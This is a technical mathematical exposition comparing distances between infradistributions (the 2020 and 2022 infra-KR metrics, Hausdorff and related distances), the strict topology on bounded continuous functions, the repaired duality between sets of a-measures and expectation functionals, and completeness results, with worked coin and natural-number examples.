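But k = (f − pg)/(1 − p), and both f and g are 1-Lipschitz and bounded by 1, so the Lipschitz constant and the norm of k are at most (1 + p)/(1 − p). By the definition of D, h′(k) − h(k) is at most D(1 + p)/(1 − p), which contradicts the inequality above.

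### Two coins

Suppose one belief about a coin allows any probability of heads in [0.2, 0.5], and another allows any in [0.3, 0.7]. If heads and tails are at distance 1, the KR distance between coins that land heads with probabilities p and q is |p − q|.

The coin in the second set furthest from the first set has p = 0.7, and it lies 0.2 from the nearest coin in the first set, which has p = 0.5. The coin in the first set furthest from the second set has p = 0.2, and it lies 0.1 from the second set. Raising a coin's offset doesn't change these distances, because the other set contains the nearest coin with the same offset. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two distances, 0.2.

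To compute the infra-KR distance, let t be the payoff on heads minus the payoff on tails. If t is positive, the worst cases are p = 0.2 and p = 0.3, so the expectations differ by 0.1t. If t is negative, the worst cases are p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, so they differ by 0.2|t|. The Lipschitz constant of the bet is |t|, so the difference in expectations divided by this constant is at most 0.2. A bet that pays 1 on tails and 0 on heads attains this maximum, since its expectations are 0.5 and 0.3.

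The supremum distance is 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on tails and −1 on heads has norm 1, and its expectations are 0 and −0.4.

### A candidate with a large offset

The 2020 distance works well for these coins but badly for some beliefs with large offsets. Let X consist of two points, 0 and 1, at distance 1, and let

hₙ(f) = min(f(1), f(0) + n).

This belief has two candidates, certainty of the point 1 with offset 0 and certainty of the point 0 with offset n. The second candidate is the worst case only if f(1) − f(0) exceeds n. For each fixed f, this is no longer true once n is large enough, and then hₙ(f) = f(1). The expectation of every f therefore converges to h(f) = f(1), its expectation under certainty of the point 1.

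The 2020 distance from hₙ to h is nevertheless 1 for every n. Let t = f(1) − f(0), and suppose t > n. The two expectations differ by t − n. The divisor is at least t, because t is the Lipschitz constant of f, and it equals t if f(1) = t/2 and f(0) = −t/2. The best ratio for a given t is then

(t − n)/t = 1 − n/t,

which approaches 1 as t grows. However large n is, some much larger bet brings the ratio close to 1.

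The Hausdorff distance is also 1. The set for hₙ contains the point mass at 0 with offset n. The closest point in the set for h is the point mass at 1 with the same offset, which is at distance 1. Increasing n raises both offsets equally, so this distance stays at 1.

The sequence hₙ has no other limit, because convergence in the 2020 distance implies that every expectation converges. The same is true of every subsequence, so none converges, even though the underlying space has only two points. Appel's 2020 compactness theorem needed a separate condition, b-uniformity, to exclude such sequences. Appel knew in 2020 that expectations could all converge without convergence in the infra-KR distance, and presented this as a difference from ordinary probability theory, but by 2022 regarded the metric itself as the mistake.

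### What squaring the norm changes

The 2022 infra-KR distance is

sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²).

For hₙ and h, the difference in expectation is still t − n. A function with f(1) − f(0) = t has norm at least t/2, so the divisor is now at least t²/4. The ratio is therefore at most 4(t − n)/t², which is largest at t = 2n, where it equals 1/n. For n ≥ 2, the payoffs f(1) = n and f(0) = −n achieve this value. Their expectation is 0 under hₙ and n under h, and the divisor is max(1, 2n, n²) = n². The distance is thus 1/n, and hₙ converges to h.

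Squaring the norm reduces the influence of very large bets. If h and h′ are normalized and have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, their expectations of f differ by at most 2‖f‖. The 2022 ratio is then at most 2/‖f‖, so a bet of norm 200 or more contributes at most 0.01. The corresponding bound for the 2020 distance is 2, whatever the size of the bet, so two beliefs are close only if they nearly agree, relative to the size of the bet, even on arbitrarily large bets.

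According to Appel, any exponent greater than 1 would work in place of 2. With exponent a, the distance from hₙ to h shrinks in proportion to n^(1−a) for large n.

The new divisor is never smaller than the old one, so the 2022 distance is never greater than the 2020 distance. The two distances are equal whenever both functionals scale with the payoff, because test functions alone then determine the 2020 distance, and both divisors are 1 for a test function. The change therefore doesn't affect distances between probability distributions or between crisp infradistributions.

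| Pair of beliefs | Supremum distance | Hausdorff distance | 2020 infra-KR | 2022 infra-KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point masses at 1 − 10⁻ⁿ and at 1 | 2 | 10⁻ⁿ | 10⁻ⁿ | 10⁻ⁿ |
| Coins with heads in [0.2, 0.5] and in [0.3, 0.7] | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coin with offsets 1/p − 1, and certainty of heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| hₙ and its limit h, for n ≥ 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |

The 1/4 in the third row comes from a bet that pays 2 on heads and −2 on tails. Its expectation is 1 under the belief with offsets and 2 under certainty of heads, and the difference of 1 is divided by 4.

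Of the two distances, only the 2020 one is equivalent to Hausdorff distance. The 2022 distance between hₙ and h tends to 0 while their Hausdorff distance stays at 1, so no constant factor can relate the two. A proof that converts convergence of functionals into Hausdorff convergence of sets applies to the 2020 distance and does not automatically carry over to the 2022 distance.

Appel's 2022 definition includes an extra object with infinite expectations. This object is infinitely far from every other inframeasure, so Appel specifies its neighbourhoods separately, using the sets of inframeasures with h(0) > n. Appel states that the resulting topology is the I-topology, but did not publish the proofs, which are 115 pages long and available on request.

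### Distances from computer science

Computer scientists need similar distances for programs that combine random choices with the choices of an unpredictable scheduler. The possible behaviours of such a program form a convex set of distributions, because the scheduler can choose by tossing a coin. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, measure the distance between two such sets by the Hausdorff distance, using the Kantorovich distance between individual distributions. The Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It differs from the KR distance when points are far apart. For two point masses at distance 10, it is 10, but the KR distance is 2 because its test functions lie between −1 and 1.

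Their main theorem characterizes this Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance by simple rules, for sets consisting of all mixtures of finitely many distributions with finite support. Suppose S₁ and T₁ are at distance ε₁, and S₂ and T₂ are at distance ε₂. If the scheduler chooses between the two sets in each pair (S₁, S₂) and (T₁, T₂), the two combined sets are at most max(ε₁, ε₂) apart. If a coin instead selects the first set in each pair with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, the two mixed sets are at most pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂ apart. The theorem implies that the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance is the largest one that obeys these rules and does not exceed the original distance on point masses.

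Both infra-KR distances satisfy the same two rules, even for beliefs with offsets. A choice by the scheduler takes the minimum of two expectations, and a coin toss takes their weighted average. If the two expectations change by at most ε₁ and ε₂, their minimum changes by at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and their weighted average changes by at most the average of ε₁ and ε₂ with the same weights. A follow-up, *Combining nondeterminism, probability, and termination* (2020), extends the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance to subdistributions, whose mass may be less than 1. These are more like a-measures but still have no offset.

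*Complete Quasi-Metrics for Hyperspaces, Continuous Valuations, and Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2017) compares functionals with sets, as Appel does. A prevision is a continuous functional that satisfies F(af) = a·F(f) for a ≥ 0. The superlinear previsions are those that give the worst-case expectation over a compact convex set of measures. The distance from F to F′ is the largest amount by which F(f) exceeds F′(f) over 1-Lipschitz functions f with values between 0 and some constant. This distance is a quasi-metric, meaning it need not be symmetric.

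For worst-case expectations over sets of measures of mass at most 1, Goubault-Larrecq proves that this quasi-metric equals a one-sided Hausdorff distance. Let F and F′ be the worst-case expectations over Q and Q′, and suppose some G′ in Q′ lies further than t from every G in Q. Then for each G there is a test function, which may depend on G, whose expectation under G exceeds its expectation under G′ by more than t. A minimax theorem, which needs Q to be compact and convex, shows that a single function f works for every G in Q. Therefore F(f) > G′(f) + t ≥ F′(f) + t. Appel's Hahn–Banach argument serves the same purpose when the beliefs have offsets.

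In 2022 Appel also defined a one-sided distance, which keeps the divisor max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖²) but counts only the functions on which the first belief has the lower expectation. For example, widening the interval for a coin's probability of heads from [0.2, 0.5] to [0.2, 0.7] lowers the worst-case expectation of a bet on tails from 0.5 to 0.3 and raises no expectation. The one-sided distance is 0.2 from the wider interval to the narrower one, and 0 in the opposite direction.

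### Distances based on the probabilities of events

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) defines a distance between capacities. A capacity assigns each event a number between 0 and 1 and need not be additive. One example is the lower probability of a set of distributions, which gives each event its smallest probability over the set. The distance between two capacities is the largest difference between their Choquet integrals of the same function, over a chosen class of functions. The Choquet integral of a non-negative function f is the area under the curve that plots the capacity of the event f ≥ t against t. For an ordinary probability distribution, it equals the expectation.

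A lower probability can lose information about the set of distributions it comes from. On three outcomes, let the first belief consist of all mixtures of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and let the second consist of all mixtures of these two distributions and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The added distribution does not lower the minimum probability of any event, so both sets have the same lower probability, and any distance between capacities is 0 for this pair. But a bet that pays 0, 2 and 1 on the three outcomes has worst-case expectation 1.0 under the first belief and 0.9 under the second. The two beliefs are therefore different infradistributions, and both infra-KR distances between them are positive.

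Chau and colleagues prove that the Choquet integral of a lower probability never exceeds the worst-case expectation. They state that the two are equal if the lower probability is 2-monotone, meaning that its values on A ∪ B and A ∩ B add up to at least as much as its values on A and B, for any events A and B. The equality also requires the set to contain every distribution that gives each event at least its lower probability. In the example, the lower probability is 2-monotone, but the Choquet integral of the bet is 0.9, below the first belief's worst-case expectation of 1.0.

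The distance of Chau and colleagues is infinite between any two different capacities if the test functions are dense among the bounded continuous functions. Such a class contains arbitrarily large functions, and multiplying a function by a positive constant multiplies its Choquet integral by the same constant. A sequence could therefore converge only by eventually equaling its limit, although Chau and colleagues state that with such a class their distance describes the convergence of all Choquet integrals of bounded continuous functions. Restricting the class to the KR test functions makes every distance finite, and the distance between the intervals [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.7] is again 0.2.

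## Continuity of the expectation functional on non-compact spaces

The expectation h(fₙ) should approach h(f) whenever the payoff functions fₙ approach f. On a compact space it is enough to consider uniform convergence, and every functional with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous under it. On a non-compact space such as the natural numbers, some functionals are monotone, concave, normalized and continuous under uniform convergence, yet no set of a-measures produces them. Appel overlooked these functionals in 2020, and the 2022 definition is based on the correction.

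### Which functions should count as close

Let fₙ and f be bounded continuous functions on a Polish space X. There are four candidates for what "fₙ approaches f" might mean:

- Uniform convergence: the largest gap between fₙ and f over the whole space tends to 0.
- Pointwise convergence: fₙ(x) tends to f(x) at each point x, at a speed that may depend on x.
- Compact convergence: the largest gap over each compact set tends to 0.
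- Strict convergence: fₙ converges to f on each compact set in this way, and one bound holds for all the fₙ.

On the natural numbers, the compact sets are the finite sets. The function that is 0 up to n and 1 beyond n therefore converges strictly to 0 as n grows, but not uniformly, since its maximum is always 1. The function that is 2ⁿ⁺¹ at n and 0 elsewhere converges to 0 on every compact set but not strictly, since these functions have no common bound.

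If more sequences converge, continuity is a stronger condition on a functional. Under compact convergence it is too strong, because it excludes the geometric distribution that gives n probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. This distribution assigns expectation 1 to every function in the last example, but their limit has expectation 0. Pointwise convergence has the same defect, since it is equivalent to compact convergence on the natural numbers.

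Appel arrived at strict convergence by letting the distribution vary as well. If μₙ converges weakly to μ, and fₙ converges to f, then μₙ(fₙ) should converge to μ(f). Strict convergence guarantees this. A weakly convergent sequence on a Polish space is tight, so for any ε > 0 some compact set K holds all but ε of the probability under every μₙ. If B bounds all the functions, then

|μₙ(fₙ) − μ(f)| ≤ max over K of |fₙ − f| + 2Bε + |μₙ(f) − μ(f)|,

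and the first and last terms tend to 0.

For expectations to converge whenever the measures converge weakly, fₙ must converge to f uniformly on every compact set. Suppose this fails on some compact set K. Then, along a subsequence, there are points xₙ in K, converging to a point x, where fₙ and f differ by at least some fixed δ. The point masses at xₙ converge weakly to the point mass at x, but the expectations fₙ(xₙ) do not converge to f(x).

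Now suppose fₙ converges on every compact set but the functions have no common bound. Then, along a subsequence, there are points xₙ at which aₙ = |fₙ(xₙ)| tends to infinity. We start with a point mass at a fixed point x and move a fraction 1/√aₙ of it to xₙ. The resulting distributions converge to the original point mass, but the mass at xₙ contributes ±√aₙ to the expectation, which therefore diverges.

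### The strict topology

The strict topology is the finest locally convex topology on the bounded continuous functions that agrees with compact convergence on every norm-bounded set. "Finest" means it has the most open sets, and "locally convex" means every neighbourhood contains a convex one, which is required for the Hahn–Banach theorem.

The description of the strict topology on the natural numbers goes back to R. C. Buck's work in the 1950s. For any positive weights w(n) that tend to 0, the functions with w(n)|f(n)| < 1 for all n form a neighbourhood of zero, and every neighbourhood of zero contains one of this form. Each such neighbourhood includes functions that take arbitrarily large values at large n.

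Nendel (2022), in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$*, describes the strict topology on $C_b(X)$ for any Polish space X, under the name "mixed topology". Each basic neighbourhood of zero is defined by a number r > 0, compact sets C₁, C₂, … and positive tolerances r₁, r₂, …. It consists of all finite sums g₁ + … + gₖ of functions in $C_b(X)$ such that |gⱼ| is below rⱼ on Cⱼ and below jr everywhere. If X is compact, the strict topology is the topology of uniform convergence, which is why the August 2020 theory did not need it.

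If X is not compact, no metric induces the strict topology. A functional might then preserve the limits of all strictly convergent sequences without being continuous. Appel suspected in 2022 that such functionals exist but could not settle the question. Nendel proves that every monotone functional that preserves these limits is continuous. Expectations are monotone, so we can check their continuity with sequences.

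Appel also states that sequences are enough to determine whether a set of functions is compact. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the KR test functions form a compact set on every Polish space. This set need not be compact under uniform convergence. On the natural numbers with distance 1 between distinct points, the functions that are 1 at a single number and 0 elsewhere are KR test functions, and any two of them are at uniform distance 1.

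### Three functionals on the natural numbers

The compact almost-support of December 2020, already used to show that distance 0 means equality, provides for every ε > 0 a compact set C such that

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖ whenever f and g agree on C.

In 2022 the compact set may also depend on a bound B for the functions. For every ε > 0 and every B there is a compact set C such that

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε whenever f and g agree on C and ‖f‖, ‖g‖ ≤ B.

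The 2020 condition implies the 2022 one, because a set that works for the tolerance ε/(2B) in the 2020 condition works for ε and B in the 2022 condition. The converse fails because the 2020 condition requires one compact set to work for bets of every size.

Three functionals of a function f on {0, 1, 2, …} are examples of the different possibilities: the lower limit of f(n) as n goes to infinity, the infimum of f(n), and the infimum of f(n) + n. All three are monotone, concave, normalized and 1-Lipschitz, the last because changing f by at most δ at every number changes each functional's value by at most δ.

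Suppose an a-measure (m, b) assigns every function a value no lower than the function's lower limit. The function equal to t on every number above n and 0 elsewhere has lower limit t, so t·m({n + 1, n + 2, …}) + b ≥ t. As n grows, the mass of the tail tends to 0, which leaves b ≥ t. No finite b satisfies this for every t, so the set of a-measures that should represent the lower limit is empty, and the infimum over it is +∞.

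The functional that sends a bet f on the natural numbers to the infimum of f(n) expresses complete ignorance about which number will occur. It comes from the set of all probability distributions on those numbers, which is too large for either almost-support condition to hold. For any finite set C, the bet that pays 1 everywhere and the bet that pays 1 on C and 0 elsewhere agree on C, but their expectations are 1 and 0. The infimum is also not always attained. If f(n) = 1/(n + 1), the infimum is 0, but every distribution gives f a positive expectation.

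The functional that takes a bet f to the infimum of f(n) + n comes from the set of all pairs (μ, b) in which μ is a probability distribution with mean at most b. Every number is still possible, but the distribution certain of n has offset n. If f always pays between −B and B, then f(0) is at most B, while f(n) + n is at least n − B. Numbers above 2B are therefore never the worst case, so the finite set of numbers up to 2B determines the expectation exactly, which gives the 2022 condition.

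The 2020 condition fails for the same functional. For any finite set C, take a number N ≥ 1 outside it and compare the zero bet with one that loses t at N and pays nothing elsewhere. For t > N, their expectations are 0 and N − t. The difference divided by t, the size of the change, is 1 − N/t, the same ratio that kept the 2020 distance from shrinking. This ratio approaches 1 as t grows, so no finite C works for any ε below 1.

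| Functional | Comes from a set of a-measures | 2020 almost-support | 2022 almost-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of f(n) | No | No | No |
| Infimum of f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| Infimum of f(n) + n | Yes | No | Yes |

### The gap in the first duality proof

A proof of the duality between sets and functionals must show that the linear part of every hyperplane above the graph of h is integration against a measure. Appel's December 2020 proof assumed that every continuous linear functional on the bounded continuous functions has this form. This is true on a compact space, but on a non-compact space some linear functionals that are continuous under uniform convergence are not integration against any measure.

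Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015), in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*, construct a finitely additive probability on the natural numbers, meaning that probabilities add up over finitely many disjoint sets but perhaps not over infinitely many. Under this probability, a bounded increasing function f that never reaches its supremum s has expectation s. If the numbers up to n had positive probability, the expectation would be below s, because f is below s on all of them. Every finite set therefore has probability 0, although the whole space has probability 1.

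The lower limit is the worst-case expectation over all finitely additive probabilities that vanish on finite sets. Hyperplanes above its graph exist, but none comes from a measure. Appel remarked in the proof that this step needs only continuity and concavity, but the lower limit is a counterexample.

The theorem assumes the 2020 almost-support condition. The lower limit fails this condition, so it did not count as an infradistribution and does not refute the theorem. The proof uses the condition only in a later step, to show that the measures in the representing set lie in a compact set.

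Using it earlier closes the gap. Let φ be the linear part of a hyperplane above h, and b its height at the zero function, so that φ(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Monotonicity of h makes φ non-negative on non-negative functions. Let C be the compact set for the tolerance ε, and let f take values in [0, 1] and vanish on C. For every t > 0,

−tφ(f) + b ≥ h(−tf) ≥ −εt,

and dividing by t and letting t grow gives φ(f) ≤ ε. Now let functions gₙ ≤ 1 decrease to 0 at every point. By Dini's theorem they converge uniformly on C, and what remains outside C contributes at most ε, so φ(gₙ) tends to 0. The Daniell–Stone theorem says that a non-negative linear functional with this property is integration against a measure.

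### Continuity along decreasing families

By 2022 Appel had found exactly which functionals come from sets of a-measures, without any compactness condition. Let h be concave, monotone and 1-Lipschitz, with h(0) ≥ 0. Then h comes from a set of a-measures if and only if h(fᵢ) decreases to h(f) whenever a family of functions fᵢ decreases to f at every point.

The lower limit fails this test because the functions that are 0 up to n and 1 beyond n decrease to 0, but each has lower limit 1. The infimum of f(n) passes because two infima can be taken in either order. The same argument works for decreasing sequences and any set of a-measures, because m(fₙ) + b decreases to m(f) + b for every (m, b) in the set.

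The other direction is much harder, and Nendel has published a proof. The paper studies convex functionals U of the kind used to measure risk in finance, and the substitution h(f) = −U(−f) turns its results into results about worst-case expectations. According to Nendel, the question had been open on general Polish spaces for almost a decade before a series of papers answered it. *Monetary Utility Functions on $C_b(X)$ Spaces* (Delbaen, 2022), one of the finance papers on such spaces, needs no change of sign because it studies concave utility functions. It requires continuity along decreasing sequences, which it calls the "Fatou property".

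The difficulty is that the hypothesis concerns sequences, while the strict topology has no metric. Nendel's proof adapts the argument that every probability distribution on a Polish space is tight:

- Take a list of points x₁, x₂, … that is dense in X. Raise the payoff f by k at every point further than 1/m from x₁, …, xₗ, and taper the increase to 0 at those l points.
- As l grows, these raised payoffs decrease to f. For some l, the increase therefore adds less than ε/2ᵐ to the expectation.
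- Repeat this for m = 1, 2, 3, …, each time starting from the payoff already raised. The points that escape the full increase at every stage lie within 1/m of a finite set for each m, so they lie in a compact set.

Raising f by k outside this compact set therefore adds at most ε to its expectation. Taking all heights k together gives a strict neighbourhood of f in which the expectation rises by only a small amount. The region below the graph of h is then closed in the strict topology, so the Hahn–Banach theorem provides hyperplanes with strictly continuous linear parts. Each linear part is a measure, by the Daniell–Stone argument above. The condition h(0) ≥ 0 makes the offsets non-negative, and the Lipschitz condition keeps the masses at most 1.

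### The two halves of the strict topology

Appel calls continuity along decreasing families "Antiscott-continuity", after the Scott topology of domain theory, a branch of mathematics that models computations as limits of partial results. A set of functions is Scott-open if, whenever it contains a function, it also contains every larger function, and whenever it contains the limit of an increasing family, it also contains some member of that family. Reversing the order gives the Antiscott-open sets. For real numbers, the Scott-open sets are the half-lines (x, ∞), the Antiscott-open sets are the half-lines (−∞, y), and their intersections are the usual open intervals.

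The limits have to be pointwise. Appel's definition uses the supremum of a family, and the supremum among continuous functions may differ from the pointwise supremum. On [0, 1], every function min(1, nx) is 0 at x = 0, but the smallest continuous function above all of them is the constant 1. If that counted as their limit, even evaluation at 0 would not be Scott-continuous.

Appel's theorem is that the Scott-open and Antiscott-open sets together generate the strict topology. When limits are taken pointwise, this follows from Nendel's results. The functional that is 1 on a Scott-open set and 0 elsewhere is monotone and continuous along increasing sequences, and Nendel shows that the set must then be open in the strict topology. The same holds for Antiscott-open sets. Conversely, any function that lies between two members of one of the neighbourhoods of zero described above belongs to twice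 that neighbourhood, so an upper and a lower restriction are enough to confine a function to a given neighbourhood.

For a concave functional the two halves are not equally demanding. Suppose h is continuous along increasing families, and let gₙ decrease to 0. By concavity,

h(f + gₙ) − h(f) ≤ h(f) − h(f − gₙ).

The right side tends to 0 because f − gₙ increases to f, so h is also continuous along decreasing families. The converse is false. The functional that takes f to its infimum over ℕ is continuous along decreasing families but not along increasing ones, because the functions that are 1 up to n and 0 beyond n increase to the constant 1, but each has infimum 0.

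### Five equivalent conditions

Appel's main theorem on continuity again concerns functionals that are monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, with h(0) ≥ 0. For these, the following conditions are equivalent:

- h satisfies the 2022 almost-support condition.
- h comes from a set of a-measures and is Scott-continuous.
- h is continuous in the strict topology.
- h comes from a set of a-measures, and h(fₙ) tends to h(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f.
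- h comes from a set of a-measures, and for every number b* the minimal points with offset at most b* have compact closure.

The 2022 definition requires strict continuity, which implies the conditions about compact sets. In Appel's reading, Antiscott-continuity ensures that a representing set exists, and Scott-continuity ensures that the set is small. For the infimum of f(n) + n, the minimal points with offset at most b* are the distributions with mean at most b*, each with its mean as offset, so they form a tight family by Markov's inequality. By contrast, the minimal points for the infimum of f(n) include all the point masses, each with offset 0, and no subsequence of these converges.

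Appel's 2022 proofs do not seem to be public. This theorem no longer depends on them, because published results and one short calculation connect all five conditions.

Compactness of the minimal points makes expectations continuous along increasing sequences, as Diffractor (2021) proved in *Infra-Domain proofs 1* for inframeasures of the 2020 kind. Let fₙ increase to f, and for each n choose a minimal point (mₙ, bₙ) that nearly attains h(fₙ). If the offsets bₙ are bounded, some subsequence converges to a point (m, b) of the set. For each fixed j and all n ≥ j, mₙ(fₙ) + bₙ is at least mₙ(fⱼ) + bₙ, which tends to m(fⱼ) + b along the subsequence. Letting j grow shows that the limit of h(fₙ) is at least m(f) + b, and hence at least h(f). Unbounded offsets would make the expectations diverge, which is impossible because h(fₙ) never exceeds h(f). The argument uses compactness only for minimal points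 with bounded offsets, so it also works under the weaker condition of 2022.

Nendel supplies the next two steps. A concave monotone functional that is continuous along increasing sequences is strictly continuous. And if h is strictly continuous, then for every ε > 0 and every bound B there are a compact set C and a constant M with

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ M · max over C of |f − g| + ε

for all f and g bounded by B. If f and g agree on C, the first term vanishes and the 2022 almost-support condition remains. Continuity along strictly convergent sequences follows from strict continuity and implies continuity along increasing sequences, so it is equivalent to both.

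The remaining step leads from almost-supports back to minimal points. Let C be the compact set for tolerance 1 and bound t, and let f take values in [0, 1] and vanish on C. Every point (m, b) of the representing set with b ≤ b* satisfies

−t·m(f) + b* ≥ h(−tf) ≥ h(0) − 1 ≥ −1,

so the mass of m outside C is at most (b* + 1)/t. A large enough t makes this as small as we like for all such points at once. Their masses are at most 1, so by Prokhorov's theorem their measures have compact closure. The same inequality, applied to the hyperplanes from the Hahn–Banach theorem, shows that a representing set exists in the first place. It also explains why the compact set must depend on the size of the bet: only large bets reveal where a candidate with a large offset has its mass.

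Two of Appel's conditions, Scott-continuity and continuity along strictly convergent sequences, each imply that h comes from a set of a-measures, so requiring this separately is unnecessary. The condition on minimal points does need that requirement, because the representing set for the lower limit is empty and its minimal points trivially have compact closure.

### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Appel reports that the repaired duality still holds if all payoffs lie in [0, 1], but some of the five equivalences fail. Strict continuity is still equivalent to Scott-continuity plus the existence of a representing set. The calculation above no longer works because it uses the bets −tf for large t, which lie outside this range. Two examples show what can fail.

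On the natural numbers, let the candidates be the point mass at 0 with offset 0 and, for each n ≥ 2, the point mass at n with offset 1 − 1/n. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so candidate n can lower the worst case by at most 1/n. Changing a bet only beyond a large number N therefore has almost no effect on its expectation, and the functional is strictly continuous and satisfies the almost-support condition. Each candidate is minimal, because candidate n is the only worst case for the bet that pays 0 at n and 1 elsewhere. The offsets are all below 1, but the point masses at 2, 3, 4, … have no convergent subsequence. If losses were allowed, a bet that loses 10 at n and pays nothing elsewhere would have an expectation of about −9 for every large n, so strict continuity would also fail.

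The almost-support condition can also fail for a strictly continuous functional. On the real line, let m be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let mₙ have density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the same interval. Define h(f) as the smallest of ½m(f) and the values ½mₙ(f) + ½f(n) for n ≥ 2. For each f, mₙ(f) tends to m(f) and f(n) is nonnegative, so the values with large n can fall only slightly below ½m(f), and h is strictly continuous.

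Given a compact set, choose n outside it and take a bet that pays (1 − sin(2πnx))/2 on [0, 1] and 1 at every whole number from 2 on. Lowering the payoff to 0 in a small neighbourhood of n, outside the compact set, reduces the expectation from ¼ to ⅛. The bet oscillates faster as n grows, so no single compact set works for all bets, even though every payoff lies between 0 and 1.

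## Limits, completeness and independence from the chosen metric

Many arguments construct a belief by successive approximation. Suppose a machine is either on or off. Each hour, a machine that is off switches on with a probability somewhere in [0.2, 0.4], and a machine that is on stays on with a probability somewhere in [0.6, 0.7]. If we know only that the probability of "on" lies in [a, b], then an hour later it lies in [0.2 + 0.4a, 0.4 + 0.3b]. If the machine is initially off, the belief becomes [0.2, 0.4] after one hour, then [0.28, 0.52], then [0.312, 0.556]. Each change is at most 0.4 times the one before, so the beliefs form a Cauchy sequence, meaning its terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Solving a = 0.2 + 0.4a and b = 0.4 + 0.3b gives the limit [1/3, 4/7], which stays the same after another hour.

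With infinitely many states, we usually cannot solve for the limit, so we need completeness to know that it exists. In December 2020, Appel proved a general convergence theorem for crisp infradistributions. Suppose the states have a complete metric d in which no two are more than 1 apart, and a rule assigns each state a compact convex set of distributions over the next state. Suppose also that, for some c < 1, the sets for any two states x and y are at Hausdorff distance at most c·d(x, y). Then applying the rule repeatedly to any crisp starting belief gives the same limit, which is the only crisp belief that the rule leaves unchanged. The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, which requires a complete space. In the example, c is 0.4.

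### Uniform limits in the August 2020 version

The August 2020 version measures distance by the largest difference in expectation over payoff functions with values in [0, 1]. Most of the conditions that define an infradistribution carry over to limits easily. Concavity, monotonicity and normalization each involve only finitely many functions at a time, so they hold for the limit whenever the expectation of every function converges.

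A finite Lipschitz constant does not pass to the limit. With a single possible outcome, a payoff is a number t between 0 and 1, and we can let

hₙ(t) = min(√t, nt).

Each hₙ is concave, monotone and normalized, with Lipschitz constant n. Its largest gap from √t is 1/(4n), at t = 1/(4n²). The sequence therefore converges to √t, which is not Lipschitz.

Uniform continuity is preserved in the limit. Suppose that hₙ is within ε of h everywhere, and that payoff functions less than δ apart have expectations under hₙ that differ by at most ε. Their expectations under h then differ by at most 3ε. This is why the August definition requires only uniform continuity.

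### Completeness of the 2020 distance

In December 2020 Appel required a finite Lipschitz constant after all. The condition now survives limits because payoffs may include arbitrarily large losses. Let λ* be the supremum of the masses in H, which equals the Lipschitz constant of h. A certain loss of t has expectation

h(−t) = inf { b − λt : (λμ, b) in H },

so h(−t)/t tends to −λ* as t grows. For t ≥ 1, the 2020 infra-KR distance also divides the difference in expectation for this bet by t. Two infradistributions at distance r therefore have Lipschitz constants that differ by at most r, and along a Cauchy sequence the constants converge to a finite number. In the example with √t, payoffs cannot be negative, so no bet reveals how large the masses have become.

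Appel's Proposition 43 states that if the metric on X is complete, the infradistributions on X are complete under the 2020 distance. In the proof, a Cauchy sequence of functionals hₙ corresponds to a Cauchy sequence of closed sets Hₙ, because the 2020 distance equals the Hausdorff distance. The closed subsets of a complete metric space are complete under Hausdorff distance, so the Hₙ converge to a closed set H, which consists of all limits of sequences that take one point from each Hₙ.

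We still have to check that H is an infradistribution. If points (mₙ, bₙ) of Hₙ converge to (m, b), then the points (mₙ, bₙ + c) converge to (m, b + c), so H is upper complete. Mixtures of two convergent sequences converge to the mixture of their limits, so H is convex. The expectations of the constants 0 and 1 converge, so H is normalized.

The December definition also requires the measures that occur in an infradistribution to lie in a compact set. This is equivalent to the corresponding functional having compact almost-support and a finite Lipschitz constant. Let Pₙ and P be the sets of measures that occur in Hₙ and H, respectively. Ignoring offsets never increases a distance, so Pₙ converges to P in Hausdorff distance.

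Given ε > 0, we can choose n so that every measure in P lies within ε/2 of one in Pₙ. Since Pₙ lies in a compact set, we can pick finitely many measures such that each member of Pₙ is within ε/2 of one of them. Each member of P is then within ε of one of these measures. In a complete space, a set that allows such a finite approximation for every ε has compact closure, so P lies in a compact set.

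### Does the metric on X matter?

Both infra-KR distances depend on the metric on X, because it determines which functions are Lipschitz. A Polish space usually has many complete metrics. On the real line, |x − y| and |x³ − y³| are both complete metrics with the same open sets, but the points n and n + 1/n are 1/n apart under the first and more than 3n apart under the second. The KR distance between the point masses at these points is therefore 1/n under the first metric and 2 under the second. So whether two sequences of beliefs approach each other can depend on the choice of metric.

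But these point masses have no limit. Appel's Proposition 44 states that if a sequence of infradistributions converges to an infradistribution under one complete metric on X, it converges to the same limit under every other complete metric on X.

For closed sets in general, Hausdorff convergence can depend on the chosen metric. On the real line, the set {1 + 1/n, 2 + 1/n, 3 + 1/n, …} is at Hausdorff distance 1/n from {1, 2, 3, …} under |x − y|, so the sets converge as n grows. Under |x³ − y³|, the Hausdorff distance is infinite for every n ≥ 2, because the distance in this metric from k + 1/n to the nearest whole number grows without limit as k does. Infradistributions avoid this problem because their sets are unbounded only in the direction of larger offsets.

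Suppose Hₙ converges to H under the first metric. Appel's proof first cuts every set at some finite offset b* ≥ 1, keeping only the pairs with offset at most b*. The cut sets also converge, but this needs an argument, because a point of Hₙ just below the cut may have its nearest neighbour in H just above it. Mixing the point with a small amount of some pair in Hₙ whose offset is 0, which exists by normalization, avoids this problem. If Hₙ and H are less than ε apart, a weight of ε/b* on that pair lowers the offset to at most b* − ε, so the nearest neighbour of the mixture falls below the cut. If λ* bounds all the masses, the total distance from the original point to the mixture and then to that neighbour is at most 2ε(1 + λ*/b*), which tends to 0 with ε.

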